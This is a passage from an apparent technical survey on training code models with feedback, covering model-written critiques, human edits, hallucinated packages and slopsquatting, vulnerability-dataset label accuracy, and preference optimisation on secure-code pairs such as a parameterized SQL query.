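Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one in 62.8% of comparisons on naturally occurring errors, counting ties as half. These errors came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier human rater had marked down for a clear fault. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time.

The contractors who wrote the human critiques reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took a median of about 50 minutes per critique and could run the code and consult reference manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. These contractors produced ChatGPT's training data, so the comparison is a fair test of ordinary labelling, though not of the best human reviewers. Style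 also affects preferences, which may make the models look better than they are.

In another test, the team ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

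These percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the total, the same as an unaided second reading would find, but contractors would have reread only a quarter of the answers. The result is good evidence that a critic can choose which labels to recheck, and weaker evidence that it helps people see faults they would otherwise miss. Some contractors may also have accepted a false complaint.

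### More bugs found, more bugs invented

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention a real bug, and also more likely to invent one. OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a search. CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques of each answer, and a program chose the one with the highest value of

$$r + \lambda n$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $n$ is the number of passages in the code that the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is the amount each of those passages adds to the total. Suppose one critique comments on two passages and scores 2.0, and another comments on five and scores 1.4. The first has the higher total when $\lambda$ is 0.1 (2.2 to 1.9), and the second does when $\lambda$ is 0.3 (2.9 to 2.6).

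CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer invented problems than ChatGPT's but more than people's. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they often kept the comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. These joint critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented problems and nitpicks, though still more than those people wrote alone. Raters preferred the joint critiques to unaided human ones 60.4% of the time, no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone.

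The people therefore helped mainly by removing false claims. This is valuable when the critiques guide training labels, because an invented bug can get a good answer rejected. McAleese and colleagues don't know how many false claims are worth accepting to find another real bug. To find out, they would have to collect a separate training set at each setting and train an assistant on it, which they considered too expensive.

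For the same reason, they didn't test whether better critiques lead to a better assistant. They assumed that contractors who catch more bugs produce better training data, but acknowledged that a critic could introduce a consistent bias. A critic that always flags the same harmless habit would skew the labels in one direction, and this error wouldn't cancel out over many labels as random mistakes partly do.

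One experiment measured whether critiques improve labels. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming-contest problem, only one of which passed its tests, and had 20 minutes to identify the passing one without running the code. Critiques did not help them significantly. The critic was an early version that wrote one critique per solution, so a stronger one might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that more bug reports lead to better labels.

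### From CriticGPT to code review

A year and a half later, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described a successor that OpenAI uses to review real pull requests. They write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". CriticGPT saw only a request and a short piece of code written in response, while the new reviewer can search the whole project and run code. These abilities helped it catch more critical problems with fewer false alarms.

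OpenAI also accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. A comment is worth showing if this quantity is positive:

$$p\,C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - (1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose a reviewer's comment has probability $p$ of being correct. A correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. Commenting then saves an average of $80p - 30$ minutes, so the reviewer should comment only when $p$ is at least 37.5%. If a training program reads the comment instead of a person, checking takes almost no time, and the threshold falls to 25%.

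Trębacz and colleagues similarly want the automatic checks used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they are oversensitive, and the reviewer that developers see to be more selective. They warn against using one model for both purposes, because an assistant trained with an oversensitive checker may learn to write overly cautious code. A critic that helps people label training data should probably be closer to the selective reviewer, since a person still has to check what it reports.

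Real use produces a new kind of label for critiques, which is whether the code changes after a comment. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. For pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the figure was 46%. Like other implicit feedback, this label is ambiguous, because an author may ignore a comment either because it is wrong or because fixing the problem would take too long.

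Other projects have found that model assistance improves preference labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which covers general preference data including code, gives agreement rates of 81% for people working alone, 87% for people working with a language model, and 93% when the system also retrieved relevant examples. The advantage over people working alone was greatest on tasks with objective answers. But higher agreement doesn't always mean higher accuracy, since people who consult the same model may share its mistakes.

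### Paying one person to find faults and another to fix them

NVIDIA collected written feedback and repairs from separate groups of people. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes this part of the project, which used the same vendors and much the same rules as the comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each answer, beginning with one of a set of fixed phrases that ranged from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". As with the comparisons, NVIDIA kept the three reviews of each answer that agreed most.

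The feedback is less precise than the annotation of `open_safe` because it covers the whole answer and has no fields for line numbers, kind of fault or severity. But three reviewers may notice three different faults. The dataset contains feedback on 18,404 coding answers. The feedback on code averages 519 characters, compared with 438 for the dataset as a whole, which the team attributes to the concrete problems that annotators can point out in code.

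A different group then edited the answers to follow the feedback. They skipped answers that most reviewers had rated perfectly helpful, and those rated not helpful, which would have needed a complete rewrite. The 3,548 edited coding answers therefore exclude the worst code.

Some editors ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. When Wang and colleagues inspected such disagreements, they found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors. They attribute this to the time an editor has to spend repairing a major fault after admitting to it, whereas a reviewer can report it without extra work. Editors often ignored feedback early in the project, and NVIDIA had some of these edits redone. The bad edits NVIDIA published concern general and scientific questions, but the incentive not to admit faults should be at least as strong in code, where repairing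 one fault can mean restructuring a whole program.

This finding is a good argument against paying one person a flat fee to both mark a fault and repair it. The problem hardly arises in OpenAI's tampering process, because the unaltered code already contains the fix.

The coding edits also increased the average answer length by 35%, from 2,244 characters to 3,026, while edited answers in the other categories stayed within about 100 characters of their original length. The team thinks editors added comments, explanations and handling for unusual cases. NVIDIA had told reviewers to consider whether the code had enough comments, so training on these edits would give a model the same house style as training on NVIDIA's preference labels.

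NVIDIA used the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits answers. Together they raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 85.0 to 87.0 on Arena Hard. This benchmark is a set of difficult requests, more than half of them about code, and a language model judges the answers. An editing model trained without feedback scored 84.5, slightly below the original answers.

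Unlike OpenAI, the team also trained assistants on the improved answers. The score of the Llama model that had written the original answers rose from 85.0 to 88.4. It's unclear how much of this gain came from the feedback, because the system also generated several answers to each request and used another model to pick the best. Picking the best of 16 answers without any feedback had already scored 88.5. A different Llama model's score rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but it learned from answers that a stronger model had written.

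### Training on written feedback

An earlier paper, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), tested human feedback on code more directly. It used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and a collection of beginners' Python exercises. One exercise was to sum the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The model's code sorted the list and added the first three numbers, and the annotator wrote that it also had to ignore zero and negative numbers.

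Annotators chose failed programs that looked easy to correct, explained what was wrong with each one and how to fix it, and then repaired it with as few changes as possible. The project collected 195 such examples. Each took an average of 27 minutes and cost $23, for a total of about $4,500.

Chen and colleagues used 44 of the examples to train a second copy of the model to repair code based on feedback. This copy then repaired other failed programs, and the team kept 78 repairs that passed the tests. They then trained the original model to write the repaired programs directly from the exercise descriptions. The share of test exercises it solved on the first attempt rose from 26% to 36%. Training on the annotators' own repairs gave 33%, but with about 100 test exercises, the gap between 36% and 33% is too small to matter. Training on the collection's reference solutions lowered the share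 to 22%, and the team suggests that these solutions differed too much from how the model normally writes.

Feedback and repairs from InstructGPT gave only 25% at best. Its feedback often praised faulty code or restated the exercise, and it addressed an average of 1.1 bugs per program, compared with 1.8 for human feedback. But InstructGPT also replaced the repair model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the quality of the feedback. CriticGPT's results a year later suggest that humans had already lost their advantage on short programs. The repair model also did worse when feedback covered several bugs, which supports writing one annotation per bug.

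### Feedback at the faulty step

Newer methods don't need a separate repair model. They compare the probabilities that one model gives the same answer before and after it reads the feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses this quantity for each token:

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{before}}(y_i)}$$

Here $y_i$ is one token of the original answer. The model predicts it from the request and the earlier tokens in the answer, first without the feedback ($p_{\text{before}}$) and then with it ($p_{\text{after}}$). If the probability of `startswith` on line 3 of `open_safe` falls from 0.6 to 0.1 when the comment about `/safedir_old` is added to the input, the quantity is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, or about −1.8, and training makes that token less likely. The word `return` two lines later has nearly the same probability either way, so training hardly changes it.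 Training can therefore target the faulty code even when the feedback doesn't mention a line number, but only if the model can interpret the feedback well enough to apply it.

That method learns from real users' follow-up messages, such as a complaint that the assistant ignored an instruction. This human feedback is not specifically about code. Much of the related work uses other sources of feedback. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use runtime errors and comments from model judges. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) trains a model to give first answers more like those it gives after a critique.

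A coding agent's mistake may lie in one step out of hundreds. In *OPRD*, Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) give a teacher copy of the model a reminder only at the step after a missed warning. For example, if a test fails and the agent edits an unrelated file, the reminder can point to the test's error message. A second reminder, based on the final test results, stays in place throughout the run. The reminders come from test results, tool output and records of the agent's run. The student copy, which never receives reminders, learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

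This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's solve rate by an average of 11.3 percentage points across three versions of SWE-bench. The gain also includes the effect of two rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, one of them on 8,000 successful runs, so the reminders account for only part of it. *HINT-SD* (2026) better isolates the effect of where feedback is placed. On tasks that involve calling functions and operating apps, feedback only at the steps relevant to a failure worked better than feedback at every step. A language model generates that feedback, so the method depends on the model diagnosing the failure correctly.

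The hints that Cursor used to train Composer 2.5 work in a similar way. Cursor writes that "we construct" the hints and never mentions human annotators. Its one example is a list of the available tools, which a program can produce without human help whenever the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist. Cursor also used hints to change coding style, and somebody presumably decided which style was better. But a general rule about style is different from an engineer's report on a particular piece of code, and Cursor gives no sign of having collected such reports for this purpose.

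## Invented packages and functions as negative examples

*Hallucinated code* is code that uses packages, functions or parameters that do not exist, or that otherwise contradicts its context. It is an attractive source of negative examples because a program can check in seconds whether a package or function exists, while a reviewer can take most of an hour to check a report of a subtle bug. However, a simple lookup gives the wrong answer surprisingly often.

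### Kinds of hallucinated code and how to find them

| Kind | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Package that doesn't exist | `npm install react-codeshift`, a blend of two real JavaScript tools, react-codemod and jscodeshift | Look the name up in the *registry*, the public catalogue from which developers install packages |
| Function or parameter that doesn't exist | `open(path, safe=True)`, although Python's `open` has no `safe` option | Compare the call with the installed library, run a type checker, or run the code |
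| Real feature from the wrong version | `plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)`, which older versions of the plotting library Matplotlib accept and newer ones reject | The same checks, with the project's exact library versions installed |
| Code that contradicts the project | `open_logged(path)` in a bank's software, where that function also needs the user's name | Type-check or run the whole project, or ask someone who knows it |

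Definitions of hallucination differ somewhat. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts real packages from the wrong ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package suggested for a Python program. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), which sorted hallucinations by hand, found that conflicts with the user's requirements were especially common. Looking up names can't detect these conflicts, because code can violate a requirement even when every name in it is real. For example, a developer might ask for a function that refuses paths outside one folder and get one without that check.

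Type checkers can find many of the other faults without running the code, but their labels are unreliable. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) tested mypy and Pyright on Python code from six older or smaller models. They report that 8.1% to 40% of responses used library features that don't exist, and that the tools detected 14% to 85% of these cases, depending on the model and the tasks.

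The first range is probably too high, because the team counted every program that stopped with one of four Python errors, including the general "wrong type" error. When they inspected 600 such failures by hand, they traced only 6% to 15% directly to the library's definitions. Many more came from data that changed type as the program ran. In two of the three task collections, about a third came from unclear tasks.

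The inspection also showed that tools often flagged a faulty program for the wrong reason. On data science tasks, the type checkers flagged 56.7% of the sampled failures but identified the actual fault in only 37.6%. On another collection, the figures were 19.0% and 4.0%. In one collection, only 28% of the GPT-3.5 programs that Pyright flagged actually failed, so turning these warnings directly into negative examples would penalise a lot of working code.

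People did better at this narrow task. Two annotators independently labelled a third of the 600 failures and mostly agreed, with an average kappa of 0.79. But they already knew that each program had failed, and they had a detailed rubric for explaining why.

### How often models invent packages

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) is the largest early study. The team gave 16 models popular questions from Stack Overflow and tasks that a language model had written from descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. The team collected package names from install commands in the answers and asked each model which packages its code required and which would help with the task. They compared these names with lists from PyPI and npm, the main Python and JavaScript registries.

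Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were on neither list, including 205,474 different invented names. On average, OpenAI's models invented 5.2% of their package names and open models invented 21.7%. Most invented names weren't simple misspellings, since only 13.4% of those for Python were within two characters of a real name. Another 8.7% of the invented Python names belonged to real JavaScript packages.

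To see whether the invented names were random, the team took 500 requests that had produced one and repeated each ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the requests and never came back for 39%. A name that always recurs is a consistent error that training can target, but one that never recurs may not be worth a preference pair.

Repetition also creates the security risk. Installing a package that doesn't exist normally fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker registers one that models often invent, the same install command will fetch the attacker's code. This is usually called *slopsquatting*, a term Seth Larson suggested in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025). In January 2026, security researcher Charlie Eriksen registered `react-codeshift` as an experiment. Within weeks, 237 projects on GitHub had downloaded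 it automatically, as 張 (2026) reports in *幽靈依賴*. Coding agents make the problem worse because they can run the install command themselves.

The 2024 rates are now mainly of historical interest. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names against the live registries that November. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight small open models.

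| Model | Invented share of package names | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.59% | Spracklen and colleagues, 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.76% | same |
| Open models, average | 21.7% | same |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | Churilov, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | same |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | same |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | same |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | same |
| Eight small open models, Python only | 24.7% | *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, 2026 |

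The leading open model has caught up with the commercial ones, but the commercial models look no better than in 2024. The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took package names from install commands and import statements, while the earlier study got most of its names by asking the models for lists. Stronger models have also come out since April.

All of these models answered from memory. Giving the small models relevant package information cut their rate from 24.7% to 11.5%. TrendAI's *slopsquatting when ai agents hallucinate malicious packages* found that, on 100 tasks, coding agents with web search invented roughly half as many package names as models without it.

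### From a flagged snippet to a training pair

Miranda-Pena and colleagues give an example that shows how much care a pair needs. A model used `CountVectorizer`, a tool from the library scikit-learn that counts the words in a set of texts, and gave it a parameter that doesn't exist. Suppose a developer flags the line. The finished pair could be:

```python
# Rejected
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\W')

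# Chosen
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english')
```

The project should first confirm the fault. Running the rejected line with the project's version of scikit-learn produces an error message containing `punctuation_pattern`. For a package, the project should check that the name isn't part of the language itself, an internal package, or a module whose package has a different name, and then look it up in the registry.

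The valid example in the pair should differ from the invalid one as little as possible. Here, deleting the parameter is enough, because `CountVectorizer` ignores punctuation by default.

Someone then has to check that the partner does what the developer wanted. A careless repair might replace `punctuation_pattern` with the real parameter `token_pattern`. The line would run and pass any lookup, but `token_pattern=r'\W'` makes the tool count punctuation marks and spaces instead of words. A test on the text "Red, red wine!" would expose the error, because the correct version counts "red" twice and "wine" once, while the careless one counts a comma, two spaces and an exclamation mark.

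The record should include the versions of Python and scikit-learn, the error message and the date. It also helps to put the versions into the request that the model sees in training, because a parameter that doesn't exist in scikit-learn 1.5 may be added in 1.6, which would make a label that doesn't specify the version wrong.

If an answer recommends four real packages and one invented one, rejecting all of it would penalise the real names too. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* (2026) therefore splits each answer into valid names to keep and invented names to suppress. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) uses DPO to address a related fault, in which agents call tools they don't have. When the necessary tool is missing, it makes an honest refusal the chosen answer. Similarly, when no package is suitable, the chosen answer could admit that the model knows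 of none and write the function directly.

### Real names labelled as invented

Churilov's corrections to earlier versions of the study show how a registry check can mislabel real packages. The first count attributed 1,394 invented mentions to Claude Haiku 4.5, but 189 of them were correct import statements. The image-processing package `opencv-python`, for example, appears in code as `import cv2`, so a program that looks up `cv2` is checking the wrong name. Another 51 mentions referred to packages that already existed but were missing from an outdated list, and one was a variant spelling of a real name. If a company had trained on the original labels, about 17% of these negative examples would have taught the model to avoid real packages.

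Some errors of this kind may remain. Programs built with Ember, a JavaScript framework, can correctly import `@ember/service`, although npm has no separate package of that name. Four such Ember names account for 148 of the 209 JavaScript mentions on Churilov's list of names that all five models invent. The correction for import statements covers only Python, so some of those 148 may be valid. Built-in modules can also be mistaken for invented packages. In the study of small open models, counting Python's own modules as invented would have raised the measured rate from 24.7% to 32.3%.

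A wrong name can also pass a registry lookup. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, checked four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages, and all four existed on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may suggest for extracting tables from PDF files. The correct package is `tabula-py`, while `tabula` formats text tables, cannot read PDFs, and was last released in 2012. A human label is clearly better than the registry's here, because a developer who tried `tabula` would immediately notice that it was the wrong package.

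Private code can also be mistaken for invented code. A bank's internal package appears in no public registry, so an outside contractor or a lookup program would label it as invented, though any of the bank's developers would recognise it. The most practical solution is to run the check inside the developer's own environment, where the package manager can already find internal packages, and to export only the result.

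Annotators who don't know a library may struggle to spot invented names, because these usually sound right and some real names sound odd. Even specialists can overlook a version in which a name was real. Miranda-Pena and colleagues present `use_line_collection` as an imaginary feature, but Matplotlib used to print a warning that advised people to set it. Models are not dependable judges either. In the 2024 study, three of four models could tell real from invented names more than 75% of the time, but the fourth, CodeLlama, labeled most names valid.

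### Labels that expire

A label that marks a package as invented can also become wrong within months if someone registers the name. Of 2,282 names that models had invented in April 2026, people had registered only 25, or about 1%, by early November. At least one of the new packages contained malware. Churilov's list of commonly invented names had become public by accident, but people registered the published names no faster than the others, though the comparison could have detected only a large effect.

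Mistakes in the original check therefore cause more wrong labels in a company's training set than new registrations do. But the rare label that goes out of date can do more damage. If an attacker registers an invented name and the company then refreshes its labels, the company marks the name as valid, and training makes the model recommend it more.

Recording dates helps, but someone still has to choose which date counts. Churilov treats a package as real if it existed when the model wrote the code. Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *Importing Phantoms*, also count a package as invented if it first appeared after the model's training data ended, since the model could only have guessed the name. Their rule protects better against planted packages, but it doesn't suit an agent that can search the web, because the agent may have found a new, legitimate package through its documentation.

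Library features go out of date faster than package names because libraries change with every release. For features, training the model to follow the documentation it is given may work better than teaching it which names are currently wrong. In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built about 2,000 examples for this. GPT-4 read the release notes of data science libraries and wrote two equivalent programs for each change, one for the old version and one for the new, which human experts reviewed. The model being trained then received the old program and a description of the change, and had to write the new program.

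These examples contain everything a preference pair needs, but Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A program that wasn't valid Python earned −2, and any other program earned

$$3.5s - 1.5$$

where $s$ is its similarity to the expert-approved version, from 0 to 1. With one of two reinforcement learning algorithms, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 67.3% to 78.7% on tasks involving made-up library changes that it could not have memorised. Its score on a general coding test fell by 2.4 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples gained only 2.1 points on the library tasks and cost more than 11 on the general test.

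The reward can be almost as high for an invented name as for the correct one. If one character in a 40-character line is wrong, $s$ is about 0.975 and the reward is 1.91 out of a possible 2, even if that character turns a real function into one that doesn't exist. But requiring an exact match worked worse, probably because the model then seldom earned any reward to learn from. A better reward might keep the similarity score but add a large penalty when a name doesn't exist in the target version.

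### Training against invented packages

The most detailed training experiments on package names make almost no use of developers' own labels. In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues filtered out invented names and fine-tuned two models on about 560,000 remaining valid responses. DeepSeek Coder's rate of invented packages fell from 16.14% to 2.66%, but the share of problems it solved on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. CodeLlama's rate fell from 26.28% to 10.27%, and its HumanEval score fell from 19.6% to 16.4%.

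The team trained the models to list packages, not to write programs. This may explain much of DeepSeek's lost coding ability, so the result shouldn't count as evidence that reducing invented names necessarily makes code worse.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried a more targeted method called *adaptive unlearning*. The model lists the packages for a task, and a program labels each name by checking a saved copy of PyPI's index. Training then raises the probability of the valid names and lowers that of the invented ones. For the invented names it uses this loss:

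$$-\log \sigma(-\beta\,\Delta_l)$$

As in DPO, $\Delta_l$ measures how much more likely the rejected text has become since training began. The formula is DPO's loss without the chosen answer, so the rejected text doesn't have to be paired with a preferred alternative. A separate term keeps the model's predictions for all other words close to those of the original model. The team's first version left that term out, and the model became much worse at coding.

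The team also trained two DeepSeek models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, using each half of the method alone. The coding score is an average over four tests.

| Training | Invented, 7B | Coding, 7B | Invented, 16B | Coding, 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.23% | 66.98 | 27.75% | 77.40 |
| Raise valid names only | 12.06% | 68.12 | 24.08% | 63.95 |
| Lower invented names only | 12.42% | 68.70 | 7.11% | 61.97 |
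| Both | 2.56% | 68.57 | 6.13% | 73.17 |

These results support pairing each invented name with a valid one. If training only makes an invented name less likely, the model may invent another in its place. The effect is clear for the smaller model. For the larger one, most of the improvement came from making invented names less likely, and adding valid names mainly preserved its coding ability.

The very low rates warrant some caution. The team trained on only 20 requests, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested on 40 rewordings of them. The experiment shows that the model learned more than the exact wording, but not that it would invent fewer packages for a new kind of task.

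The method also treats any package listed in the registry as a good answer, even if it suits the task poorly. In one example, the request was for a fast Python web framework for very heavy traffic. Training replaced the invented names `wsgi` and `asgi` with `uvicorn`, a sensible suggestion, and `wsgiref`, a basic reference implementation that comes with Python. An experienced web developer would probably have rejected `wsgiref`.

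People played only a small part in all this work. Experts checked the programs for ReCode, and annotators sorted the causes of 600 failures, but neither project compared training on developers' labels with training on automatic ones. Existing collections of hallucinated code, such as CodeHalu and Collu-Bench, don't easily fill this gap because, according to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, they either lack requests in ordinary language or compare answers with one exact solution instead of running tests.

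### Rare packages

A model can invent package names less often by suggesting only famous packages. In the 2024 study, models that named fewer different packages also invented fewer, and the team suggested that coding models should keep to a smaller list of well-known packages. This would be a reasonable default for a beginner. But for someone who works with an unusual scientific file format, the right package may have only a few hundred users, and an assistant that never mentions it is less useful even though it makes fewer mistakes.

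Refusing to answer can improve the figures in the same way. GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate in Churilov's test per package name (5.02%) but the best per request (2.15%), partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of requests.

The training experiments would not have revealed whether the model suggested rare packages less often after training, because they measured coding ability with short exercises that rarely need any outside package. A direct test would give the model tasks that only an obscure but real package handles well, and compare how often it suggests that package before and after training. The training set could include such tasks too, with the obscure package in the chosen answer and an invented name in the rejected one. Developers who use these packages would be the best people to write the tasks, since popularity figures and a general annotator's memory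 both favour well-known packages.

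## Insecure code as negative examples

Code that calls an invented function usually fails the first time it runs, but insecure code usually runs, passes its tests and does what the developer asked, so a developer can easily accept it. Projects therefore take most of their security labels from expert review, static analysers, tests that trigger the flaw, and the security fixes in a codebase's history.

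Labels usually refer to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's public catalogue of kinds of software flaw. *PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) counts 943 entries in it. CWE-22 covers access to files outside a permitted folder, which is the fault in `open_safe`. CWE-89 covers SQL injection, where text from a user changes the meaning of a database command. A separate list, CVE, numbers individual flaws in particular products.

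### How accurate the labels are

Security fixes are the easiest source of negative examples. A dataset marks every function that a fix changed as vulnerable in its old form and safe in its new form, so the two versions make a preference pair. But a fix often changes other code too. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected accuracy figures for seven datasets, partly by having three reviewers check 50 functions from each by hand. In the four datasets that label functions automatically, between 25% and 60% of the "vulnerable" labels were right. Devign used paid reviewers to judge the fixes, but only 24% of its labels were right, partly because it still labelled every function that a fix touched. The most accurate earlier dataset, SVEN, reached 94%, but experts had checked it function by function, and it has only 803 vulnerable functions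 and covers nine kinds of weakness.

Ding and colleagues used two stricter labeling rules for their own dataset, PrimeVul. The first labels a function as vulnerable only if the fix changed nothing else, and 86% of those labels were right. The second relies on experts' descriptions of the flaw in a public database, and 92% of those labels were right. Each figure comes from a sample of 50 and could easily be off by around ten percentage points.

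Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, have since audited all 35,849 "vulnerable" labels in three of these datasets by running the code. An AI agent rebuilt the old and fixed versions of each program and tried to trigger the flaw in both. Because a failed attack alone is weak evidence that code is safe, the agent could reject a label only if its attack reached the disputed line and it could find in the source code why no harm followed.

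| Dataset | Right, by hand | Confirmed by running | Rejected | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 40.5% | 43.4% | 16.1% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 55.7% | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86% to 92% | 92.2% | 1.5% | 6.3% |

The audit counts any real defect in the function, even one unrelated to the fix, which may explain part of BigVul's higher figure. Two reviewers who didn't know the agent's decisions agreed with at least 90% of the sampled confirmations and 92.6% of the sampled rejections in every dataset.

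A fix in zstd, a compression library, shows how the errors arise. The fix changed four functions, and BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. The agent traced the flaw, a missing check on the space left in an output buffer, to one of them. The fix only added debugging messages to the other three. Preference pairs built from those three would teach an assistant that code with debugging messages is safer.

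Wrong labels also make the models trained on them look more accurate than they are. On BigVul's original labels, 91% of the warnings from the detector LineVul were correct, compared with 47% on the corrected labels. Anyone who wants to use such a detector as a reward model should know which labels were used to score it.

"Safe" labels are doubtful too. *Beyond the Diff* (2026), which describes another dataset built from fixes, warns that a fix may be incomplete and that the code it leaves unchanged may contain undiscovered flaws. When Zhang and Chen pooled their three datasets, about 10% of the distinct functions labelled vulnerable were also labelled safe elsewhere in the pooled data.

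Expert review isn't fully reliable either. Two research groups separately checked the same 70 BigVul functions and agreed on 77% of them, with a kappa of 0.55. One group judged that none of the functions it called vulnerable could be confirmed as such without the surrounding program, so an annotator who sees only a snippet will often have to guess.

A test that triggers the flaw is the strongest evidence, but few exist. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that 78.9% of CVEs have no public demonstration, and that one benchmark started with 448 CVEs and ended with 23 working exploits. Agents have made such tests much cheaper to produce. Zhang and Chen's whole audit cost $60,000, or less than $2 per function. However, it covers only C and C++, which dominate the common datasets according to *A Systematic Literature Review on Detecting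 Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025). It also needs a fixed version to compare with, which fresh code from an assistant doesn't have.

Static analysers can check new code, but only for weaknesses they have rules for. PurpCode used Amazon's CodeGuru, which has 131 documented detectors for Python. Run on 8,005 Python snippets from a public vulnerability database, CodeGuru confirmed a flaw in 1,934, or 24%. The rest must be a mixture of wrong labels and flaws that CodeGuru missed, but the count alone doesn't show how many there are of each. Analysers also raise false alarms. For example, a rule against building database queries from joined strings may flag a query whose parts all come from a fixed list inside the program.

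### A database query as a preference pair

Suppose a developer asks for a function that looks up a user by name. The assistant writes this version, which becomes the rejected answer:

```python
1  def find_user(conn, name):
2      query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
3      return conn.execute(query).fetchone()
```

The chosen answer uses a *parameterized query*, which sends the command and the name to the database separately:

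```python
1  def find_user(conn, name):
2      query = "SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = ?"
3      return conn.execute(query, (name,)).fetchone()
```

Only the end of line 2 and the arguments on line 3 differ. A reviewer could annotate the pair like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Place | Line 2, where the code joins `name` to the command |
| Kind | CWE-89, SQL injection |
| Explanation | A quotation mark in `name` ends the text early, and the database reads whatever follows as part of the command. |
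| Fix | Put `?` in the command and pass `name` as a separate value. |
| Test | Store a user called O'Brien and look them up. The rejected version causes a database error, and the chosen version returns the user. |

A test can reveal the flaw without simulating an attack. Entering an ordinary surname with an apostrophe, such as O'Brien, is enough to show that the database is treating part of the name as a command. Both the secure and insecure versions would pass a test that uses only names like "Smith".

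### Why DPO can handle such pairs poorly

DPO compares two answers through the summed log-probabilities of their tokens. Tokens before the first difference cancel exactly because the model predicts them from identical text. Shared tokens after that point cancel only approximately because the text before them differs. For example, both versions of `find_user` end in `.fetchone()`, but training makes it more likely in the secure version and less likely in the insecure one. These adjustments are irrelevant to security, and a long function can contain hundreds of them alongside a handful of tokens that matter.

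Training can also make both the chosen and rejected answers less likely, as in Yin and colleagues' example. This happens easily when the two are nearly identical, because almost any change that lowers the probability of the insecure version will affect the secure one.

A popular variant called SimPO has a further problem. It does without the frozen copy of the model and compares averages per token:

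$$\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. If the secure version has 60 tokens and the insecure one 50, each shared token counts for 1/60 in the first term and 1/50 in the second. Training rewards a wider gap between the terms, and making the shared opening *less* likely widens it. Security fixes usually add code, so the secure version is often longer, and SimPO then slightly rewards lowering the probability of code that both versions need.

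*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) gives a simpler explanation: a loss spread over every token weakens the signal from the few that matter. It proposes restricting the preference loss to those tokens.

### Localized Preference Optimization

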